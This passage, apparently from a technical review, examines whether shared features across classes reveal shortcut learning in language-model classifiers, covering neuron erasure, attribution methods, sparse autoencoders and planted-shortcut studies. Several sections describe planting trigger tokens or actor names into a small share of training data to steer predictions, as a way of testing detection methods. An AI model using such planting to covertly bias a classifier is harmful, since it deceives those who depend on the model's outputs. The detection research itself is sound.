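Averaging over many texts makes the result less automatic, because each class's list comes from different texts. Scoring each class's logit separately also makes it less automatic, but this can rank a word near the top for both classes even when the word has no effect on the prediction. For example, if a word adds 3.0 to both logits, the two contributions cancel. An analyst who sees the word on both lists may wrongly conclude that the model uses it to choose between the classes.

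### Removing one class's neurons

Erasing neurons tests whether the shared ones affect the model's predictions. Haider and colleagues took the 30% to 50% of neurons in the penultimate layer that were most active for a target class and set their activations to zero. They then measured accuracy on the target class and on the other classes. Ideally, erasure would destroy the model's ability to recognise the target class without affecting the others. If the chosen neurons carried no information about a text's class, erasing them should harm accuracy about equally for all classes.

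The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. AG News contains news stories on world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. GPT-2 and BERT were fine-tuned on the tasks, while Llama-3.2-3B received a few examples in the prompt.

| Model and dataset | Target class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG News | −87.1 | −15.5 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | −81.0 | −15.4 |
| BERT, AG News | −27.1 | +1.2 |
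| Llama, AG News | −93.4 | −66.0 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | −99.2 | −91.2 |

In GPT-2, the other classes lost about 15 points, as expected if the classes share neurons, but the target class lost more than five times as much. The sets therefore contained a great deal of information about individual classes despite their overlap, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that overlap shows a lack of class-specific features.

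The Llama results look more favourable to that idea, since the other classes lost nearly as much accuracy as the target class. However, zeroing so many neurons also damaged the model in general. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when a model predicts the next word less well, rose from 7.0 to about 12 or 13. This damage probably explains some of the lost accuracy, though the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by at most about 2 points.

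Layer depth also matters. In a GPT-2 fine-tuned to recognise emotions in short messages, masking neurons in the second or third layer reduced performance on the target class by about 70 points and on the other classes by more than 50. In the twelfth and last layer, masking reduced performance by 57 points on the target class and 6 on the others. An analyst who looked only at the early layers would think the model barely separates the emotions.

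The results also depended heavily on the method used to rank neurons. Removing the top 30% of neurons from GPT-2 on the emotion task lowered accuracy on the target class by 73.5 points with max activation, 52.4 with probeless and only 5.2 with probe analysis. The neurons the probe used most were evidently not the ones the model's own predictions depended on.

Antverg and Belinkov found a similar mismatch in multilingual models. They tested neuron rankings for 13 grammatical properties across nine languages by training probes on the top-ranked neurons and by changing those neurons inside the model. The probeless ranking was not the best for training probes, but its neurons had more influence on the model's predictions than those from two probe-based rankings. A model therefore doesn't always use the information that a probe can extract. Two classes might share many neurons in a probe's ranking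 even though the model relies on other neurons.

There is no known correct ranking to check these against. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues) describes ground-truth labels for neurons as impractical to create and notes that the field lacks standard measures for comparing methods.

### Shared neurons with different activation ranges

Haider and colleagues offer an explanation of how shared neurons can still distinguish classes. They found that a neuron's activations on the texts of one class roughly follow a bell curve, and that different classes often have curves with different centres. Their method, NeuronLens, assigns each class a range of activations instead of the whole neuron:

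range for class c = [μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

Here μ is the neuron's average activation on texts of class c, and σ is the standard deviation. If the activations were normally distributed, the range would cover about 99% of the class's texts. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on sports stories and 5 on business stories, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. The ranges are 0.75 to 3.25 and 3.75 to 6.25. The neuron belongs to both feature sets, but its activation is enough to tell the two topics apart because the ranges don't overlap.

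To test the idea, the team repeated the erasure experiment but zeroed a neuron only when its activation fell within the target class's range. For GPT-2 on AG News, accuracy on the target class fell by 84.9 points, almost as much as before, while the loss for the other classes shrank from 15.5 points to 6.3. On DBPedia-14, the loss for the other classes shrank from 15.4 points to 1.5. With Llama, the other classes still lost 48.4 points on AG News and 66.3 on DBPedia-14. Although range masking preserved more of GPT-2's accuracy on the other AG News classes, it reduced the model's average confidence in the correct label for those classes by 22 points, compared with 16 for ordinary masking.

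The paper's measurements of overlap between ranges are more mixed than its abstract, which describes the overlap as minimal. The team compared the activations of every pair of classes in each neuron. In GPT-2, about 24% of the comparisons on AG News overlapped by more than 75%, as did 26% on the emotion task and 9% on DBPedia-14. In Llama, the figure for the emotion task was 42%. Counting shared neurons does not show how much the classes' ranges overlap. Among the neurons that ranked in GPT-2's top 5% for all four AG News classes, one had partly separate ranges for the classes, while another had four ranges that coincided completely.

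Separate ranges show that a neuron's activity is related to the class, but not why. A neuron that responds to exclamation marks would also have different ranges for positive and negative reviews in the skewed film-review data. Haider and colleagues did examine the texts at different points of a range. One Llama neuron that they associate with science and technology had stories about microchips in the middle of its range and stories that mixed technology with business, such as one about subscription plans, at the top. This is suggestive, but Google's Gemini Pro identified the themes after being told the class labels and each text's position in the range, which makes it easier to find a pattern that fits.

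### Tokens that count for two classes

Overlap between important words is easier to interpret than overlap between neurons, because people can read the words. In *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, Hou and Castanon (2023) counted important words in versions of RoBERTa trained on AG News and on SST-2, the task of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

For each predicted class, they added up a token's attribution scores over all the texts and gave less weight to tokens that are common in Wikipedia. They then took the k highest-scoring tokens for each class and calculated

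overlap = tokens shared, summed over all pairs of classes / (number of pairs × k)

The table shows the result for SST-2 with k = 50. The first three methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. Decoded Grad-CAM, Hou and Castanon's own method, calculates scores in a later layer of the network and maps them back to the words of the text.

| Attribution method | Model | Tokens shared | Overlap |
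|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | RoBERTa-large | 3 | 6% |
| Integrated gradients | RoBERTa-large | 5 | 10% |
| Smoothed gradient | RoBERTa-large | 6 | 12% |
| Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 7 | RoBERTa-base | 0 | 0% |

The first three methods were applied to the same model, but the smoothed gradient gave twice as much overlap as the simple gradient. The counts are small, so the difference could be partly due to chance, but it can't come from the model's learned features, which were the same each time.

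These percentages aren't comparable with the 60% for GPT-2's neurons because the overlap expected by chance is different. Two random lists of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 would share 50 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.25 tokens on average, or 0.5% of each list. An overlap of 10% is therefore about 20 times the chance level for tokens, whereas 60% is only twice the chance level for the neurons.

Some of the shared words on SST-2 clearly express an opinion, such as "dreadful", "stupid" and "tedious". Gradient methods ranked these words highly for both positive and negative predictions. That would make sense if the scores measured how much a word mattered but not in which direction. A word that pushed strongly against a positive prediction would then also score highly, as "tedious" might in a review that calls a film "never tedious". Decoded Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero, which may be one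 reason its lists didn't overlap.

AG News had much more overlap. One method was based on Shapley values, which average a token's effect over many orders of adding the tokens to the text. Its top 50 tokens for world news and its top 50 for sport had 20 in common, including weekdays, the news agencies Reuters and AP, and pieces of capitalised datelines, such as "ASHINGTON" and "ONDON". Decoded Grad-CAM found no shared tokens for the same two classes on a similar RoBERTa-base model.

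Datelines are plausible spurious cues, since where a reporter filed a story doesn't define its topic. But their presence on both lists doesn't establish that the model relies on them as a shortcut. A token that counts equally towards world news and sport can't help the model choose between those two classes, though it might help separate both from science and technology. The Shapley lists for sport and for science and technology shared only three tokens, which is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it.

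Hou and Castanon instead treat overlap as a fault in the attribution method, arguing that a strong sign of a positive review shouldn't also be a strong sign of a negative one. They suggest that the competing methods pick up words that matter for sentence structure but not for the class. Haider and colleagues also treat overlapping neurons as a problem for attribution, because they undermine the practice of assigning each neuron to one concept. Neither paper presents overlap as proof that a model relies on shortcuts.

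Judging attribution methods by low overlap can also penalize an accurate method, because a model may really rely on the same words for two classes. Hou and Castanon's other test shows that low overlap and accurate attribution can conflict. They hid the tokens that each method ranked as most important and tracked how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. The table gives the AG News model's average accuracy as they hid more of the text, so a lower figure means that the model depended more on the highly ranked tokens.

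| Attribution method | Average accuracy while hiding tokens |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.567 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.661 |
| Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 6 | 0.739 |
| Random order | 0.841 |

The Shapley ranking overlapped far more between classes than the Decoded Grad-CAM ranking did, but it was better at finding the tokens the predictions depended on. Hou and Castanon caution that hiding words produces unnatural text, which may have favoured some methods. On SST-2, their own method did best on both tests, although the competing methods there explained a larger model.

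### Separate features can be spurious too

The amount of overlap between class-specific features, whether high or low, doesn't show whether a model relies on shortcuts. For example, if every positive review in a training set ends in an exclamation mark and every negative one ends in a full stop, a classifier could look only at the last character. It would then have one important token for each class, and the two feature sets would have nothing in common even though both are entirely spurious.

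The cue words that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI follow this pattern, since each was associated with a particular label. A model that relied on such words would have a separate list for each label, and a chart of its features might look more convincing than one for a model that compared the two sentences. A model that compares the sentences properly has to use the same words for every label, because whether "dog" supports entailment or contradiction depends on what the premise says about the dog.

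### Looking for features behind shared mistakes

Ordinary overlap concerns features that matter for different predictions. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) instead looks for features shared by texts that belong to different classes but receive the same prediction, which are more closely connected to shortcuts. For example, a classifier may correctly label an enthusiastic review positive and wrongly do the same for "Complete waste of two hours of my time!" Whatever the two reviews have in common in the model's activations is a candidate for the shortcut.

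The method has three steps:

1. For each class, collect held-out texts that the model labels correctly as that class and texts from other classes that it wrongly assigns to it.
2. Find a small set of directions in the model's activations that is enough to produce the shared prediction. A second term in the loss keeps the reduced activations close to the originals.
3. Refit the final layer so that it classifies the full activations correctly but does badly when it receives only the part along those directions.

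The earlier classifier that scored reviews as opinion + 3 × mark shows why this can work. The enthusiastic review has activations (1, 1), and the complaint has (−1, 1). If only the mark remains, both reviews score 3, so the model still classifies both as positive. If only the opinion remains, they score 1 and −1, so it classifies only the first as positive. The mark therefore accounts for both original predictions, and the method can identify that direction without using the fact that it represents punctuation.

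A model may make few errors on the available texts, so Zheng and colleagues divided each class into high-loss and low-loss halves as rough substitutes for the wrong and right predictions. They also kept only texts on which the model was confident. On MultiNLI, where the known cue is negation, the method raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 67.0% to 74.3% and left average accuracy about the same. On CivilComments, where the cue is a mention of a group of people, worst-group accuracy rose from 58.5% to 79.9%, while average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 88.5%. The researchers used group labels to measure these results, but not to find the directions or train the new layer.

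The gains don't prove that the directions represent the suspected cues. In a test on chest X-rays, the method still helped with random directions in place of the learned ones, though leaving out this part of the training gave the worst result. A shared mistake can also come from the intended feature. If a model takes a sarcastic review literally, its activations may represent a favourable opinion, just as they do for a sincere review. The direction that explains both predictions then represents the opinion, and it would be wrong to train the final layer not to use it.

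### Overlap depends on the chosen units

An analyst can also change the amount of overlap by choosing different units. Suppose a model represents sport as (1, 0) and business as (0, 1) in two neurons, so the topics share no neurons. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns these into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each topic now uses both neurons, so the overlap has gone from 0% to 100%. If we rotate the final layer's weights in the same way, every score stays the same.

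Individual neurons are more significant than this in some parts of a language model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared different units in Llama 3.1 8B on a grammar task, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They ranked units by their contribution to the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the top ones, replaced the rest with their average activations, and counted how many units the model needed to behave as before.

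In each layer, a block called an MLP transforms every token's activations separately. Arora and colleagues needed about a hundredth as many units when they used the neurons inside these blocks as when they used the blocks' outputs. With an improved attribution method, about 200 inner neurons were enough for almost normal performance. They suggest that fewer units are needed because a nonlinear function acts on each inner neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. The outputs mix the inner neurons together. Haider and colleagues measured overlap in the activations that one layer passes to the next, so their figures might differ for the inner neurons.

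Sparse autoencoders offer another choice of units, with many rarely active features intended to undo superposition. The amount of sharing between classes still depends partly on how researchers train the autoencoder, so shared features don't necessarily reflect real similarities between the classes. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence explicit by training an autoencoder to learn which features belong to which classes while it learns the features themselves. The paper uses activations from an image model, but the design doesn't depend on images.

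The autoencoder has 16,384 features for 1,000 image classes. A table records how strongly each feature is assigned to each class, on a scale from 0 to 1, and training rewards the autoencoder when the features active on an image are assigned to its class. Stępień and colleagues fix the table's total in advance so that the average feature is assigned to 40 classes. Some features can be assigned to one class and others to many, but because the researchers set the average amount of sharing, it isn't a finding about the image model.

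A feature exclusive to one class also doesn't necessarily represent what defines that class. A snow feature could be exclusive to huskies if huskies were the only animals photographed in snow. The method changes what the autoencoder learns, too. The version that the team compared most directly with an ordinary autoencoder reproduced 93.4% of the variation in the activations, while the ordinary one reproduced 97.3%.

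As a control, Stępień and colleagues trained the same autoencoder with shuffled class labels, then used the table to classify new pictures by adding up the links between their active features and each class. Accuracy was 75% to 80% with the real labels and 0.1% with the shuffled ones, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. The links therefore reflected a real pattern in the pictures, but the control doesn't show whether that pattern was the animal or the snow.

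### Controls that would make overlap informative

An analyst should first repeat the whole overlap calculation with shuffled labels, using the same attribution method and feature-set size. Random sets show how much overlap arises if the ranking is arbitrary, and shuffled labels show how much arises if the same features rank highly whatever the class. The measured overlap means little without both baselines. The result should also hold across several attribution methods, set sizes and layers.

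The scores should be signed and measure how much a feature raises one class relative to the others. With more than two classes, the analyst can then see whether a feature supports two classes against a third or has no effect on any choice between them. With two classes, the sets of features selected by signed score will almost never overlap, so it makes more sense to study the individual features than to count the shared ones.

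Erasure can show whether the shared features matter. In the GPT-2 example, the two sets of 230 neurons share about 138, leaving 92 in each set that are specific to one class. The analyst could remove the shared neurons, then the 92 specific to one class, and each time compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random neurons. If removing the shared neurons harms classification of both classes much more than random removal, the model uses them for both. The shared neurons might still represent either opinion or punctuation, and distinguishing these requires a test that changes only one of them, such as a counterfactual edit.

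None of these checks establishes that overlap is a sign of shortcuts. To test this, researchers would need to measure overlap in models whose reliance they already know. They could train some classifiers on reviews where exclamation marks are equally common in both classes and others on reviews where the marks nearly always indicate praise, then edit the punctuation to confirm that only the second group relies on it. Each group should include several training runs, because reliance can vary with the random seed. As with accuracy, the value of overlap as evidence depends on a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier high overlap is in models that use the shortcut than in models that use the intended feature. A ratio well above 1 would make high overlap a useful warning, at least for similar models and cues. There is reason to expect a ratio much closer to 1, because the single opinion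 neuron has complete overlap but uses no shortcut, while the classifier that reads only the last character relies on a shortcut and shows no overlap.

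## Whether attribution can find an unknown shortcut

Reading the features that two classes share might reveal a shortcut, though counting them doesn't. If an exclamation mark is the most important token in a sentiment classifier's predictions, a developer who never suspected punctuation could notice it. This works only if the attribution method ranks a cue high when the model relies on it and low when it doesn't, and the developer recognises the cue as spurious.

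### How the main methods score a token

A language model represents each token i as a list of numbers xᵢ, called an embedding. Let f(x) be the model's score for a class, given the whole text x. The gradient ∇ᵢf(x) lists how fast the score changes as each number in xᵢ changes. The simplest attribution method uses the size of this gradient, which shows how sensitive the score is to the token but not whether the token raises or lowers it.

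Gradient times input gives a signed score. It multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds the results:

sᵢ = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

A gradient describes only tiny changes, so it can be close to zero when a model is already certain. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this by starting from a baseline b that stands for missing information. It moves from b to x in m small steps and averages the gradients along the way:

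sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢf(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

With enough steps, the scores of all the tokens add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

Removal methods, which delete or mask a token, need no gradients:

sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

LIME, the method that exposed the snow in the husky pictures, removes random combinations of tokens instead.

These methods can disagree even on a tiny model. Suppose a classifier gives "This is awesome!" a positive score of min(1, word + mark), where "word" is 1 if "awesome" is present and 0 otherwise, and "mark" is 1 if the exclamation mark is present and 0 otherwise. Either cue alone gives the full score of 1.

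| Method | "awesome" | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one token | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, both absent from the baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, mark present in the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, all combinations weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing one of the two tokens has no effect because the other still produces the full score. A developer who only removed tokens one at a time would conclude that the model ignores punctuation, even though it would classify "Complete waste of two hours of my time!" as positive. Integrated gradients identifies the exclamation mark only with a suitable baseline.

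Mathematical guarantees don't determine which baseline or method to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but that each set fixes the class of methods and the path from the baseline in advance.

### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

Researchers can't check an attribution method against an ordinary model, because they don't know which tokens the model relies on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by planting shortcuts. They copied texts from a real dataset, inserted invented tokens at random places and set the labels according to a rule about those tokens. They then added the altered texts to the original training data, making it 20% larger.

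In the simplest of the three rules, a single token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another token also appears in the text. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label.

Before testing any attribution method, the team confirmed that the models had learned the planted rules. On test texts whose labels followed these rules, every BERT trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by 0.6 points or less on average, so the shortcuts were almost undetectable from that score.

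The table shows how well each method found the planted tokens in a BERT trained on IMDB film reviews. Each figure is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top token for the simplest rule and the top two for the others.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 99% | 87% | 96% |
| LIME, 3,000 variations per text | 99% | 77% | 71% |
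| Integrated gradients, mask tokens as baseline | 99% | 62% | 61% |
| Integrated gradients, padding tokens as baseline | 28% | 47% | 27% |
| Gradient times input | 59% | 35% | 50% |

The simplest method did best, and small choices had large effects. Using the average of the gradient's components instead of its size lowered the single-token result from 99% to about 40%. On BERT, integrated gradients did no better than gradient times input when it used the baseline of zeros that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests for text.

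The best method also depended on the model. On a dataset of toxic comments, the size of the gradient found the single planted token 99% of the time in BERT but only 37% in an LSTM, an older network that reads a text in order. Gradient times input found it 41% of the time in BERT and always in the LSTM. A developer can use the protocol to choose a method by planting shortcuts in a copy of their model, although success on the simplest rule doesn't guarantee success on the others.

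The test is easier than finding a natural shortcut. The invented tokens appear nowhere else in the data, so anyone who saw one at the top of a ranking would know that something was wrong, whereas a natural shortcut may be an ordinary word like "for". Bastings and colleagues also tested only shortcuts that consist of particular tokens, and they doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts. The word-overlap rule in natural language inference would be hard to spot for the same reason, because the highlighted words would differ in every pair.

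### When the user doesn't know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help someone who has no particular cue in mind. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the pictures of one class. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding the cue to pictures from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class. They counted a model as normal if the figure was below 10% for every cue.

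The team compared maps of the important pixels on a similarity scale where unrelated images score near 0 and identical ones score 1. When a model relied on the tag and the picture contained it, the maps usually highlighted the tag, but they also highlighted it when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the similarity between a gradient map and a map of the tag alone was 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal model. A user who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which model relied on it.

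The team also looked at pictures without the tag, since a user who doesn't suspect a cue may never examine a picture that contains it. They conclude that the maps for such pictures wouldn't alert the user. Their figures support this conclusion less clearly than the one about false alarms. For three of the four methods, the normal model's maps and the shortcut model's maps had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which the paper mostly counts as weak, so the shortcut changed the maps. But developers rarely have a normal model for comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

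In a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without an explanation, the median rating for a model that relied on a spurious cue was 4. With any of three kinds of explanation, the median was 3 among people who hadn't been warned about spurious cues, so the explanations made them more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only one method brought the median below 3. That method measures how much a model depends on a concept the user specifies, so the user must already suspect that concept.

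Adebayo and colleagues advise using attribution to confirm a suspected shortcut, by examining inputs that contain the cue and computing scores for the class it should favour. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations. The image results may also not transfer directly to text. But the blurred background, which all the pixel-based methods struggled to reveal, has a plausible counterpart in a text's tone or phrasing, since no single token carries either.

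### Tracing actor names through the model

Token scores don't show how a model uses a cue. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural shortcut and traced it through GPT-2. They put one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, altering 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 0.3%. A developer who read 100 training reviews at random would have about a one-in-four chance of seeing an altered one.

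The table shows the accuracy of the trained models on the same test reviews with different names inserted.

| Reviews | Original actor | Actor linked to positive reviews | Actor linked to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

To find where this happened, the team ran the model on a review with a planted name and replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from the same review with a neutral name. The prediction changed most when they replaced the activations of an attention head in the last layer, and less when they replaced those of two heads in the layer before it. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. These three heads attended strongly to the planted name and pushed the final prediction towards the associated label.

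Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision. The heads come late in the network, but they use information that the model stores at the name's position. GPT-2 computes that information from the name and the words before it, so the information can't reflect anything the reviewer says later.

Their method, head-based token attribution, first selects the heads that most affect the choice between the two labels. It then scores each token by

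sᵢ = Σ aᵢ · d(xᵢW), summed over the selected heads

Here aᵢ is the attention that a head gives to token i when the model makes its prediction, and xᵢ now stands for the token's activations just before that head. W is the matrix that turns those activations into the head's output, and d measures how much that output favours one label over the other. Suppose one head gives an actor's name an attention of 0.6 and the output from that token favours "negative" by 5 points, while the word "dozed" gets an attention of 0.1 and favours "negative" by 2. The name scores 3 and "dozed" 0.2. (The numbers are invented.)

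The team tested whether the planted name scored higher than a random name in the same review. Head-based attribution and LIME separated the two kinds of name about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. Head-based attribution left a wider gap between the two groups' scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold, and it needed one model run per text, compared with 3,000 for LIME. But the team already knew to look at names. In reviews without planted names, head-based attribution also gave high scores to legitimate words such as "good", so a high score alone does not show that a token is spurious.

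Misleading actor names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, but by only 6 with the selected heads switched off. Switching off those heads changed accuracy with the original actors by less than one point, so the model had barely needed them for ordinary reviews. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that they tested only actor names. Their method may also highlight a sentence's final full stop if the model gathers the sentence's meaning there, even though the model is using the whole sentence.

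### Reading the features of a classifier

Some cues, such as a style of request, don't belong to any particular token. A sparse autoencoder may represent them as single features. It approximates a model's activations x as

x ≈ Σ fᵢvᵢ + b

where each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is the activation of feature i on the text, and b is a constant. Most of the fᵢ are zero for any given token. A developer can train a linear classifier on these features instead of the raw activations. Its score is then Σ wᵢfᵢ plus a constant, so feature i contributes exactly wᵢfᵢ, and the developer can look at the texts that activate the features with the largest weights.

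*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., 2024), a preliminary study from the AI company Anthropic, found an unplanned shortcut this way. The researchers trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. One feature with a large weight towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. It was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless. This correlation held in the training data but had nothing to do with whether a request was dangerous. A follow-up test confirmed that both the feature-based classifier and one trained on raw activations relied on the formatting cue.

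Inspecting features can therefore reveal a shortcut that nobody planted. The researchers still had to notice that formatting was irrelevant to harm, and a less obvious cue would have been harder to spot. The features also did not consistently improve accuracy over raw activations, which Bricken and colleagues call a strong baseline. The features did slightly better on some synthetic prompts and slightly worse on prompts written by people.

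### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turned this kind of inspection into a method for repairing a classifier, called SHIFT. Refitting the last layer on balanced data also repairs classifiers, but it requires texts in which the cue and the label disagree. SHIFT needs no such texts. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature affects the classifier's accuracy, using a version of integrated gradients.
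2. Have a person inspect the most influential features and decide which are irrelevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, refit the final layer on the original training data.

The researchers tested SHIFT on short professional biographies. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The researchers judged 55 of 67 influential features in the language model Pythia-70M, and 43 of 46 in Gemma 2 2B, to be irrelevant to profession, many because they responded to language associated with one gender. The table shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

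| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| After removing the same number of random features | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| After removing features judged irrelevant | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| After also refitting the final layer | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.9% | 93.1% |

The researchers refit the classifier on the original skewed data, but it could no longer get much information about gender from the activations. The method didn't work with neurons because the researchers couldn't interpret them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove, worst-group accuracy was only 41.5% in Pythia and 5.6% in Gemma, because the neurons that carried information about gender also carried information about the profession.

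The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this task is too simple to show what SHIFT can do. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a probe on an early layer of Pythia gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, about the same as with SHIFT. On the layer used in the original experiment, word deletion did worse than SHIFT, with an overall accuracy of 86.5% compared with 93.1%. But most of SHIFT's effect also came from individual words. Removing only the ten irrelevant features closest to the input gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, nearly as high as the 76.0% from removing all 55.

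A reply to the post accepts the main criticism and says there is only very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally. It adds that SHIFT may expose a cue nobody suspected, whereas a developer has to notice a cue before deleting the words that carry it. The biography experiment doesn't test that advantage, because the researchers who judged the features already knew about the gender cue they had built into the data. A stronger test would use a cue that deleting words can't remove, and would ask people who don't know how the data were made to judge the features.

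### What readable features add, and what their labels miss

Detectors of AI-written text are a less artificial case, because nobody knows in advance which cues they use. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares linear classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features with a Gemma 2 2B model fine-tuned as a detector. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that are AI-written with the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags. The new test set differs systematically from the training data.

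| Detector | Matching test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 98.0 | 75.2 |
| Features of the fine-tuned model | 97.5 | 76.1 |
| Features of the original model, ready-made autoencoder | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Features of the original model, autoencoder adapted to the training texts | 92.6 | 92.2 |

A developer who looked only at the matching test set would choose the fine-tuned model, which did worst on the new one. The better results in the last two rows seem to come from leaving the language model's weights unchanged. The sparse autoencoder alone doesn't explain them, because sparse-autoencoder features from the fine-tuned model did almost as badly as the fine-tuned model itself. A linear probe on the original model's raw activations might have done just as well, but the comparison doesn't include one. Dugan and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers on sparse-autoencoder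 features performed only about as well as ordinary probes.

The features add a description of what the detector responds to. Google's Gemini wrote a short label for each feature from texts that activated it to different degrees. The team then checked whether Gemini could use the label to predict how strongly other texts would activate the feature, and built a second set of detectors from only the features whose labels passed. The adapted detector still scored 92.2 on the new test set, but the detector with the ready-made autoencoder fell from 88.9 to 80.9.

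The labels proved useful on a collection of academic peer reviews, where every trained detector was almost perfect. One influential feature responded to double colons after bold headings, which occurred in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 GPT-4o reviews. Whether this is a shortcut depends on the detector's purpose. If a model formats its reviews this way in every setting, the colons are good evidence that it wrote them, but anyone could remove the colons without changing the content. Dugan and colleagues leave that judgment to whoever audits the detector.

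A label describes the texts that activate a feature but doesn't establish what the feature does in the classifier. To test the feature's effect, the team asked Gemini to rewrite documents to remove only the property named in the label, then compared the change in the detector's score with the change predicted from the feature's importance. The two changes had the same direction for 89% to 99% of features on the peer reviews, but only 60% to 81% on the more varied general collection. Unrelated changes would agree in direction about half the time. Some of the disagreement may come from rewrites that changed more than the named property.

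Labels can also leave out a condition. Suppose a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello". The label "the name Tom" would pass the check perfectly but be wrong for texts where "Tom" appears without "Hello" before it. Dugan and colleagues informally checked a sample of features and found that about half of the labels were too broad to some degree.

### Searching through thousands of features

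An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, far more than a person can inspect. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) use the classifier's mistakes to rank them. For example, a user can look for features that are active mainly on technology stories the model has labelled as business. In a pilot study, five doctoral students found the rankings helpful, but some features had no clear meaning, and the short extracts shown didn't always make clear why a feature was active.

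Ranking by mistakes fails when a cue predicts the label perfectly in all the available texts, because the model then makes no mistakes that expose it. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, look at the classifier's weights instead. They use an embedding model that represents texts and short phrases in the same space, and train a linear classifier whose weights for each class start at the embedding of the class name. After training, they score each phrase c for class k by

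score = wₖ · e(c) − the lowest value of wⱼ · e(c) for any class j

where w is a class's weights and e(c) is the phrase's embedding. A language model, with help from a dictionary database, first removes phrases that relate to the meaning of any class. The highest-scoring phrases that remain are candidates for shortcuts. The method can therefore propose a cue without any counterexamples, though only if the phrase is on the list and the filter correctly judges it irrelevant.

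Searching many features also produces matches by chance, as with the search for cue words in SNLI. At the usual 5% level, about 1,640 of 32,768 unrelated features would pass a test for an association with sentiment. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals but no link of their own to the label. A linear classifier receives both versions, and each feature j gets the score

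Wⱼ = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|

An uninformative feature is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of strongly negative scores gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. To keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%, the method chooses the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

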